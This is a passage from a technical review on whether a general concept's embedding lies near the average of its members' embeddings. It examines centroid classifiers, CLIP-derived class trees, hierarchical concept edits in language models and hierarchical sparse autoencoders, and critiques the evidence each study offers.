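Mjaaland, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deductive Semantic Content Analysis at Scale in Science Education*, used far fewer examples. Their data were 2,899 answers in which physics students explained why repeated measurements vary. Human coders had sorted the answers into "limitations" of real experiments, "physical principles", "statistics" and "other". For each category, they averaged the embeddings of a few typical answers, then assigned every answer to the nearest centroid. They repeated this 100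 times for each of ten versions of six encoders, using different random subsets of the examples.

They measured agreement with the human coders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction matters because the coders had put 2,228 of the answers under "limitations". Without the answers coded as "other", the average kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the encoder and instructions, with only 28 examples per run. Two human coders had reached 0.85 on a sample of 40 answers. When the researchers included "other", kappa fell to between 0.38 and 0.46.

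The fall came from the "Other" category, which held whatever didn't fit elsewhere. Its answers were scattered among the rest, so their average didn't represent any distinct kind of answer. The encoders were then retrained on 93 labelled answers to bring answers from the same category closer together, as prototypical networks do. This only partly worked, raising kappa to between 0.50 and 0.53.

The higher scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. Mjaaland and colleagues did not train a conventional classifier on the same few examples, so the advantage of centroids over other methods is unknown. They had also used embeddings to find similar answers with different codes, and the human coders then changed 153 codes. These changes probably corrected real mistakes, but they may also have brought the human codes closer to similarity as the encoders measure it.

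### Paths through a hierarchy of images

Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit, or HCEP, uses averages to explain why a program classified an image as it did. Nguyen and colleagues represent each lowest-level class by the average CLIP embedding of its photographs, and each broader class by the average of its children. They then describe a photograph of a cat as a sum of steps down the tree:

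cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

A real photograph won't match the average cat, so the method also estimates how much of each step to include. HCEP chooses each step only from the children of the class it has just reached. An ordinary search would repeatedly choose the step that best accounts for what remains unexplained, and might combine "animal" with "vehicle". HCEP also keeps several partial paths open, so that a wrong choice near the top doesn't make every later choice wrong. A separate linear classifier then predicts the class from the estimated amounts.

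Nguyen and colleagues found that on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, HCEP recovered the correct path more accurately than the other interpretable methods, with similar classification accuracy. With only a few photographs per ImageNet class, it was more accurate at both path recovery and classification. But the ordinary search chose from the same set of steps, so HCEP's advantage over it comes from following the tree, not from representing parents by averages. No baseline used HCEP's search with another vector in place of each parent's average, such as the embedding of the parent's name.

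They also found that the vector from parent to child is nearly perpendicular to the parent, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts. Part of this result is automatic because each parent here is the average of its children. The result was also partly automatic for Park and colleagues' word lists.

### Looking for misplaced classes in Wikidata

Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, turned the usual comparison round. Wikidata is a public database that volunteers edit, and its entries often belong to several classes. Instead of averaging a class's members, Zhao and Takeda averaged the classes to which an entry belongs, using a sentence encoder on their labels and descriptions. They then measured how far the entry was from this average:

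drift = (1 − cosine) × log(n + 1)

where n is the number of classes. They flagged entries with a drift of at least 0.60.

An enzyme whose three classes all described its biochemical role scored 0.196. A Japanese railway station scored 1.482 because its ten classes included "junction station" and "human settlement", which looks like a useful warning. "Mining of metal ores" also exceeded the threshold, at 0.681, although its classes ("mining", "extractive industry" and "industry") were all correct and their only fault was that some were redundant.

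The factor log(n + 1) makes the test much stricter for entries with many classes. If the logarithm is natural, the test flags an entry with two classes when its cosine with their average is below about 0.45, and an entry with ten classes when the cosine is below 0.75. Some entries are therefore flagged because they have many classes, whether or not any class is wrong. Zhao and Takeda chose the threshold from the distribution of scores and did not check the flags against a list of known errors, so the method's accuracy is unknown. It can still suggest entries for an editor to inspect.

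### When the label is broad

Image classification allows a direct comparison between a category's name and the average of its members' names. CLIP can classify photographs without labelled examples by comparing each photograph's embedding with the text embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This works less well for broad labels such as "large man-made outdoor things", which in one dataset covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers.

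Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, proposed replacing each broad label with a list of subclasses. CLIP chooses among all the subclasses, and the program returns the broad category of the chosen one. In an appendix, they compared this method with averaging the subclasses' text embeddings into a single vector. The first column of results covers the seven datasets with known subclasses, and the second covers all 15 datasets, using subclasses suggested by the language model GPT-3.

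| How CLIP represents a broad category | Known subclasses | GPT-3's subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Its own name | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| The average of its subclasses | 81.6% | 72.3% |
| Its subclasses separately | 85.1% | 74.4% |

(The 70.0 percent is the mean of the seven scores that Novack and colleagues published for names.)

The first two rows would be equal if the names pointed in the same direction as the averages. With known subclasses, the averages did better by nearly 12 percentage points. So for these labels, CLIP's embedding of a category's name must differ noticeably from the average of its subclasses, and it is often worse for identifying the category's photographs.

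Keeping the subclasses separate gained another 3.5 points. Suppose the vectors for "castle" and "road" are at right angles. A photograph that matches "castle" perfectly has a cosine of only 0.71 with their average, so it would be assigned to a rival category with a cosine of 0.75. With ten subclasses at right angles, its cosine with the average would be 0.32. Comparing the photograph with each subclass separately avoids this drop in cosine.

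Some of the gain comes from knowing what is in the dataset. In a version of the ObjectNet dataset, the only subclass of "beverage" was "drinking cup", which isn't a kind of beverage. The subclasses of "equipment" included keyboards and tennis rackets, whereas GPT-3 suggested trowels, hoes and rakes. Accuracy on this dataset was 53.1 percent with the category names, 85.3 percent with the known subclasses and 53.5 percent with GPT-3's subclasses. But the list of subclasses doesn't have to be exact. On four sets of ImageNet categories, accuracy averaged 79.7 percent with the category names, 91.5 percent with the exact subclasses and 90.1 percent with a longer list that included subclasses not in the photographs.

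The broad label's name also remained useful when the list of subclasses was poor. In the bottom row of the table, the program multiplied each subclass's probability by that of the broad label. Without this step, accuracy rose to 86.4 percent with known subclasses but fell to 71.6 percent with GPT-3's subclasses, which is worse than using the name alone.

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found an even larger gap with a different measure. They added 820 broader categories to ImageNet's thousand classes and scored how well CLIP ranked photographs of each category above all other photographs, with 100 as a perfect score. A large CLIP model scored 33.6 when it used the broad category's name and 72.3 when each photograph received the score of its best-matching lowest-level class within the category. The second method scored higher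 for 775 of the 820 categories.

Larger models did not close the gap, but different training data nearly did. The two scores were 38.2 and 41.2 for a model trained on ImageNet-21K, whose labels include many broad categories. Xu and colleagues also found that web captions mention moderately specific concepts more often than broad ones. This fits the earlier explanation of how CLIP learns hierarchies, which depends on broad words appearing in captions.

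*MYOPIA* (2026) reports that more recent models combining vision and language are still sensitive to how specific a label is. The effect does not always go in the same direction. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-flash and other models became less accurate as questions about birds and other species became more specific. This doesn't contradict the results for CLIP, because telling closely related species apart is harder than recognising a bird. Xu and colleagues therefore compared two ways of answering the same broad question.

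### Learning which words are category names

In text too, choosing the category with the nearest name can be less accurate than training a classifier on labelled examples. For a competition, Abi Akl, Mariko and de Mazancourt (2021), in *Yseop at FinSim-3 Shared Task 2021*, assigned financial terms to 17 categories such as "bonds" and "swap". They first retrained a sentence encoder to bring definitions closer to the names of their categories. Choosing the nearest name was then correct for 73 percent of terms. With the same encoder, a logistic regression, which learns a weight for every dimension from labelled examples, reached 88.3 percent on the competition's test data. The two figures come from different sets of terms, so the gap is only approximate.

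In 2015, however, Omer Levy and colleagues found that classifiers trained to judge whether the second word in a pair names a category of the first mostly learned whether the second word was a typical category name, like "animal", and made little use of the first. Such a classifier does well in a test where most of the wrong pairs lack a typical category name, but it may also accept "banana" as a kind of animal.

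For the simplest classifiers, this weakness follows from the algebra. A linear classifier that receives the vectors of a specific word x and a general word y computes

score(x, y) = u · x + w · y + b

and accepts the pair if the score is positive. Each word contributes separately, so

score(dog, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(dog, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

If the classifier accepts both correct pairs, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so the classifier accepts at least one of the wrong pairs. No amount of training data can change this. Giving the classifier the difference between the two vectors doesn't help either, because each word still contributes separately.

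The classifier needs some measure of how the two words fit together. This could be their cosine, or it could come from phrases in text that connect them directly, like "animals such as dogs". Shwartz and Dagan (2016), in *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, combined such phrases with word vectors and reported that the method also worked for distinguishing several relations at once. A nearest-centroid classifier already has such a measure, since its score is a product of the item's vector and the centroid, but it can still mistake a related word for a member.

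### One centroid, several, or a trained classifier

A single centroid is a reasonable choice when a category has one main cluster, labelled examples are few, and categories change often. It requires estimating only one vector per category. The student answers without the "other" category and many of the support tickets roughly met these conditions.

A trained classifier can do much better than the nearest-centroid rule when members of a category vary more in some dimensions than in others. Suppose that the centroids of two equally common categories differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, and that the items in each category follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first dimension and 2 in the second. The nearest-centroid rule weights both dimensions equally and misclassifies about 31 percent of items. The best linear rule relies almost entirely on the first dimension and misclassifies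 0.6 percent. Park and colleagues make a similar correction when they fit concept vectors, giving less weight to directions in which a category's members differ. But this correction requires estimating the variation from data, and with a handful of examples in hundreds of dimensions, poor estimates may make classification worse.

Several prototypes work better than one when a category has separate clusters. In an extreme case, one category has clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both centroids are at (0, 0), so they can't distinguish the categories, and no other linear classifier can either. Two prototypes per category, one for each cluster, separate them. "Large man-made outdoor things" is a milder example, and listing its subclasses gives one prototype for each kind of thing.

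More prototypes aren't always an improvement. Comparing a ticket with its three nearest neighbours treats every past ticket as a prototype, and it did much worse than using one centroid per category. Mohanna and Ait Bachir also built an option to split large categories into clusters, but left it off because single centroids did about as well on their data. For a residual category such as "other", neither one prototype nor several may help, and it can make more sense to leave an item unclassified when its similarity to every centroid falls below a set minimum. All these methods take little compute once the embeddings exist, so the safest way to choose is to compare them on labelled items not used to compute the centroids.

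## Whether the geometry shows what a model represents

Some researchers use averages of embeddings to find out which general concepts a model has learned and how it groups specific ones under them. Accurate sorting is not enough to support such conclusions, because these averages can sort support tickets or photographs well without corresponding to anything in how the model works.

### Extracting a tree of classes

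Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, described a way to extract a hierarchy from CLIP. Their main example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer, ship and truck. The method has four steps:

1. Embed each class, using either a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" or a few photographs.
2. Merge the two closest classes into a cluster, then merge the two closest of whatever remains, and continue until there is only one cluster.
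3. Take the mean of the embeddings in each cluster as the embedding of a parent concept.
4. Compare this mean with the embeddings of candidate words, and name the parent after the closest one.

Several of the same researchers extended the method in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, which covers 13 models and four image datasets. Schwalbe and colleagues average many photographs or descriptions of each class and rescale each parent's mean to length one. They take the candidate names from WordNet and give each parent a different name.

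The third step assumes the claim about averages. Keser and colleagues assume that the members of a category are spread evenly around it, which they say is not true in general but has been a workable simplification. Schwalbe and colleagues argue that a good parent embedding should be equally close to all its children, and that the mean satisfies this. That is true for two vectors of length one, and each parent in these trees has exactly two children. But the argument only shows where a good representative of the children would lie, not that CLIP's embedding of "animal" lies there. Novack and colleagues' results with broad image labels suggest that such embeddings often lie elsewhere.

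Naming the parents doesn't test the assumption, because the program picks the closest available word, however far away it is. In one tree built from photographs alone, a parent that covered birds and deer was named "avifaunal", which refers to the birds of a region. The rule against repeated names can make such labels more likely, since another parent may already have the closest word. The number of parent names needed grows with the number of classes, from nine for ten classes to 999 for a thousand.

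### 92 percent against 46 percent

The researchers test a tree by using it to classify new photographs. They start at the top and repeatedly move to the closest child until they reach one of the original classes. In Keser and colleagues' comparison, a tree from a large CLIP model classified 92 percent of the photographs correctly, while one from a small CLIP model classified 46 percent correctly. However, the two trees also used different prompts.

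| Model | Prompt | Comparing with all ten classes | Walking down the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | "a photo of a cat" | 95% | 92% |
| Large | "cat" | 91% | 85% |
| Small | "a photo of a cat" | 69% | 67% |
| Small | "cat" | 70% | 46% |

When both models get the same prompt, the gap is 92 versus 67 percent with one prompt and 85 versus 46 percent with the other. When the prompts differ, the gap is 46 percentage points, and changing only the small model's prompt reduces it by 21 points.

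The small model's tree first separates vehicles from everything else and then tests whether the object is "meat". The candidate names may explain this odd label, because Keser and colleagues accepted any word linked to a class by relations such as "has a" or "made of", as well as "is a". They object that people don't make decisions in this sequence, but the sequence comes from their own procedure. In ordinary use, CLIP compares a photograph with the ten classes and never with a parent, and the small model did far better that way, at 70 percent.

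The ratio between the two accuracies measures how well the tree approximates the model's usual behavior. Schwalbe and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness and found that it fell steeply as the number of classes grew.

| Dataset | Classes | Comparing with all classes | Walking down the tree | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87% | 82% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
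| CUB (birds) | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68% | 18% | 26% |

Errors accumulate on the way down the tree. If each choice is correct 90 percent of the time and the choices are independent, ten choices will all be correct only 35 percent of the time. A balanced tree for a thousand classes would be ten levels deep, but the ImageNet trees had an average maximum depth of 51. Faithfulness can also overstate the agreement, since two procedures can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different photographs.

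### A tree for any data

Clustering produces a tree whether or not the data contain a hierarchy. Suppose ten classes have embeddings at right angles to one another, so every pair is equally similar. The program will still merge them pair by pair and create nine parents. The first parent will have a cosine of 0.71 with both of its children, so it could easily be mistaken for a category near its members.

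A real hierarchy would require nested partitions, and *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) warns that obtaining a tree doesn't establish them. The algorithm is also greedy, so it makes the best merge at each step and never undoes one. In an example from *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025), 30 points formed two real clusters. When the researchers added some randomness to the merging, the two clusters remained but the order of merges within each changed. The top of a tree can therefore be meaningful while its lower branches are arbitrary. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) offers a test that uses simulated data to judge which clusters reflect more than sampling variation, while limiting the chance of a false positive anywhere in the tree.

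Keser and colleagues extract trees from CLIP and compare them with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and how they relate. They added parents from an outside hierarchy to the prompt, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". The large model's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 52 percent with names from WordNet and to 54 percent with names from GPT-4. They took this as a sign that the model's knowledge conflicts with those hierarchies or lacks parts of them. But the classes whose accuracy fell most had technical parents such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", which rarely appear in captions. Repeating the test with equally unusual words that imply nothing about the hierarchy would show how much of the drop came from the wording.

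Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees themselves with three ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. For each parent in a tree, they find the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all the classes below it. If a link in the tree corresponds to δ steps down the ontology, it scores

min(1, 2/δ)

or 0 if there is no path, and the tree's score is the average over its links. Because the formula uses the covering concepts instead of the assigned names, a label like "avifaunal" costs nothing.

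Bad groupings can also score well. Suppose an ontology divides objects into animals and artefacts, with cats and dogs under mammals and cars and trucks under vehicles. A tree that pairs cats with cars and dogs with trucks gets both pairs wrong. The only category that covers either pair is "object", so the two upper links run from "object" to itself and score 1, if zero steps count as a match. Each of the four lower links spans three steps and scores 0.67. The average is 0.78, compared with 1 for the correct tree. The models in the study averaged between 0.77 and 0.89, depending on the model and ontology, so their scores mean little without the scores of random trees on the same classes.

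Schwalbe and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which more accurate classification went with less human-like trees. The correlation was −0.46 for SUMO and weaker for the other two ontologies. These figures combine all four datasets, one of which contains only birds. Almost any tree of birds fits an ontology, and the average scores for that dataset were at least 0.97 with SUMO and OpenCyc. But when the class embeddings came from text, only 4.4 percent of the bird photographs were classified correctly. Combining such a dataset with the others could produce a negative correlation even if there were no trade-off within any dataset.

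Comparing the two trees from the same model is more informative. The researchers measured how many changes would turn the tree from a model's text encoder into the tree from its image encoder, on a scale where 0 means they are identical. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.65. Random trees with a thousand classes are about 0.54 apart, and smaller random trees are closer together. So the two trees from one model were no more alike than random trees, even though CLIP's training is meant to align text with images. A tree extracted this way describes a particular set of inputs to an encoder, and a model may not have a single hierarchy.

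### Three grades of evidence

Researchers often describe three different findings in the same words. The weakest is that someone can read a hierarchy off a model's vectors. A stronger one is that the hierarchy predicts what the model does, including its mistakes. The strongest is that changing the vectors changes the model's behavior in the way the hierarchy implies. For example, if researchers move something's vector from "bird" to "fish", the model should stop classifying it as feathered but still classify it as an animal.

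A tree built from CLIP meets the first standard by construction. Faithfulness tests the second standard, and the trees pass this test for ten classes but mostly fail it for a thousand.

Work on predicting a word's hypernym (a more general term for it) from its vector goes back to Fu, Guo and colleagues' *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings* (2014). They began with the idea that adding the same offset to any word's vector might give the vector of its hypernym, just as one offset leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". In their Chinese word2vec vectors, the offset from "prawn" to "shrimp" resembled the one from "goldfish" to "fish", but not the one from "carpenter" to "laborer". They therefore grouped 15,247 training pairs by the direction of the offset and learned a matrix for each group that maps the specific word's vector as close as possible to its hypernym's.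 On new data, 81 percent of the links the method proposed were correct, and it found 68 percent of the true ones.

The average step from a category's members to its name equals the name's vector minus the members' centroid, so it would be zero if the name lay at the centroid. Fu and colleagues instead found that steps from animals to their hypernyms clustered together, including several that all lead to "fish". This suggests that the names are displaced from their centroids in a consistent direction, although the plot shows only two dimensions of the data.

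### From reading a parent to changing it

Sakata, Ito and colleagues applied learned maps to the internal layers of language models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They measured how small changes in a model's vector for a child, such as "Tokyo", at one layer affect its vector for the parent, "Japan", at a later layer. Averaging these effects over many examples gives a linear map from children to parents. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction in the space of children, such as the direction for things that are part of Japan.

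They tested four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted and tested the map on separate branches. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. They counted a parent as correctly read if its direction had the largest dot product with the child's vector. For the edits, they subtracted the old parent's direction from the child's vector and added the new parent's, then checked whether the model gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

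| How they estimated the parent's direction | Parent read correctly | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's vectors | 40% | 16% |
| Support vector machine | 55% | 35% |
| Map from child to parent | 75% | 56% |

The member centroid, in the first row, did worst on both measures. This may be partly because all of a model's vectors share a direction, which makes the averages for different parents similar. The children's vectors contained a good deal of information about their parents that simple averaging did not recover.

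In the key control for the first grade of evidence, Sakata and colleagues randomly swapped the correct parents within the same level and domain. Accuracy fell from 74–84 percent, depending on the model, to less than 2 percent, so the map captured more than the difference between general and specific concepts.

The same accuracy figures provide some evidence of the second grade. The researchers kept only examples for which the model had picked the correct parent in a multiple-choice test, so a correctly read parent is also the one the model chose. But this selection leaves out every case in which the model was wrong, and agreement on right answers could mean only that the hierarchy and the model both match the facts. A hierarchy that also predicted the model's errors would be a better guide to the model.

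Other studies look at errors. People who learn that birds have some property usually infer that robins have it too. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 language models on such inferences and found that they often succeeded in simple contexts but failed when the text also contained distracting information, sometimes doing worse than chance. According to *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024), the similarity of the two nouns explains many of the models' mistakes, both when they extend a property too far and when they fail to extend it. The researchers also located the parts of the activation space that control these inferences, and found that they reflect similarity as well as true category membership. A model that relies partly on similarity could wrongly infer that bats have feathers because "bat" is close to "bird".

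### Do the edits fit together?

The edits provide evidence of the third grade. Adding random directions of the same size succeeded only 0.14 percent of the time, so the edits did not succeed just by disturbing the model. They succeeded less often by a stricter measure, which required the intended parent to rank first among all possible answers. This happened in 31 percent of cases after the edit, compared with 1 percent before it.

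A hierarchy can be easy to read from a model but hard to control by editing. For organisms, Sakata and colleagues could read the correct parent from Qwen3 14B 80 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of their edits worked. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90 and 65 percent. A failed edit doesn't prove that a model ignores the information, since the model may use directions that the method did not find.

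To check whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy, the researchers changed only a child's immediate parent and asked the model about its higher ancestors. If the edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should also place it in Western Europe and Europe. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B changed each answer correctly for places.

| Direction used for the edit | Country | Region | Continent |
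|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's vectors | 12% | 28% | 35% |
| Support vector machine | 14% | 33% | 37% |
| Map from child to parent | 30% | 56% | 63% |

If an edit moves Tokyo to China instead, the model's answers for its region and continent should still be Eastern Asia and Asia. With the learned map, these answers remained right 85 percent of the time. Averaging did slightly better, at 87 percent, but mainly because its edits changed the country in only 29 percent of those cases.

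The continent changed about twice as often as the country did. If the same places were scored at each level, the continent changed while the country didn't in at least a third of cases. The new continent therefore can't simply have been inferred from the new country. A more likely explanation is that the direction for France contains a component for Europe, so adding France and subtracting Japan also pushes the vector from Asia towards Europe. This would happen if, in Park and colleagues' terms, a specific concept were the sum of its parent and a refinement. Sakata and colleagues say that the results don't show step-by-step reasoning through the ancestors.

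Similar effects occur outside hierarchies. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 scales from pairs of opposites such as beautiful and ugly. They pushed a model's vectors for 360 words along one scale at a time. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. In general, side effects on another scale were larger when the cosine between the two scales was larger. The angles between directions therefore matter for behavior. The side effects were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one, but so were the intended effects.

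### General features and specific ones

If a model uses the concept "dog" separately from "corgi", researchers should be able to find a part of its activity for each. They look for such parts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. A good feature is active only when the text involves one recognisable thing.

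Autoencoders have a known weakness with hierarchies. Suppose that a model's vector for a corgi is the sum of a dog part and a corgi part. An autoencoder can describe it with two features, or with one feature that contains both parts. If it learns the single feature, the "dog" feature doesn't activate for corgis, which researchers call feature absorption. We therefore can't tell from the inactive feature whether the model represents corgis as dogs. Absorption also affects averages. If every breed's feature contains the whole dog part, the average of those features will point towards "dog" because the autoencoder combined the parts to use fewer features.

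Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built a hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each general feature has 16 or 64 specific ones attached, which can be active only when the general feature is. Trained on a billion internal vectors from Gemma 2-2B, this autoencoder reconstructed the vectors more accurately than an ordinary one and showed less absorption. It also used more similar features for translations of the same sentence. To measure this, the researchers took the eight most active features for each language and counted those that appeared in only one of the two sets, so 16 would mean no overlap. Between English and French, the average was 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder.

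These results show that a hierarchical description fits the model's vectors, but some of the improvement in reconstruction comes from having many more features. The design also forces a general feature to be active whenever a specific one is, so finding them active together is not evidence about the model. Many of the learned groups reflect topic more than category. For example, "divorce" and "engagement" are grouped under "marriage", and "Stanford" under "Bay Area", although none of them is a kind of the thing it is grouped under.

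Features can also be active together without being parent and child in meaning. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the usual test made time the parent of party politics. The time feature was only weakly active in those cases. Another feature, which had no clear meaning, was active on 20 percent of all tokens and so appeared to be the parent of many others. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept, which they estimate separately.

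Another drawback of a tree is that it allows only one parent per feature. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the data to determine whether a feature has no parent, one or several. Their method accepts a set of parents only if the parents together match the child better than rival sets do, and if the child still adds something of its own. It recovered every relation in an artificial dataset with known answers. They warn that an autoencoder can reconstruct a model's vectors well and still misrepresent how its features are related. Their test for parents checks whether a child resembles the sum of its parents, whereas the claim about averages is that a parent resembles the average of its children.

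Shen and colleagues report that adding or removing their features changed a model's output more effectively than adding or removing ordinary ones. This is evidence of the third grade for single features, but not yet for the links between them. To show that a model uses "dog" separately from "corgi", a researcher would have to remove the "dog" feature, leave "corgi" in place, and check that the model loses general information about dogs but keeps information specific to corgis. Fedzechkina and colleagues' count of shared neurons can't settle this either, because it shows only which neurons respond, not what depends on them.

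### What closeness allows an observer to infer

Suppose that the embedding of "bird" passes all the geometric tests, and lies closer to the average of the birds than "animal", "mammal" or any bird left out of the average does. We may then infer that training linked the word to birds in general, and that any later process that compares these vectors, such as a search engine or CLIP's classifier, will tend to treat birds as related to "bird".

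Finding a general concept's embedding near the average of its members' embeddings does not show that the model forms the category by averaging. Training on words that occur near each other can produce much of the same arrangement, and a researcher who computes the general concept's embedding as a mean creates the arrangement by doing so. The closeness also does not show that the model uses "bird" when it answers a question about robins.

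If a category's name is embedded far from the average of its members, that is no evidence that the model lacks the category. Anyone who had tried only averages in Sakata and colleagues' experiment would have seriously underestimated what the model's vectors contain.

In a language model, whether a general concept lies near the average of its members also depends on the prompt. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared each word's vector after a neutral prompt with its vector after prompts about, for example, its category or the feelings it evokes. Words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. A category's name may therefore be close to its members after one prompt and farther away after another.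 But the pattern of relations among the words was similar across models from different developers, so which concepts are near each other is more reliable than the exact position of any one concept.
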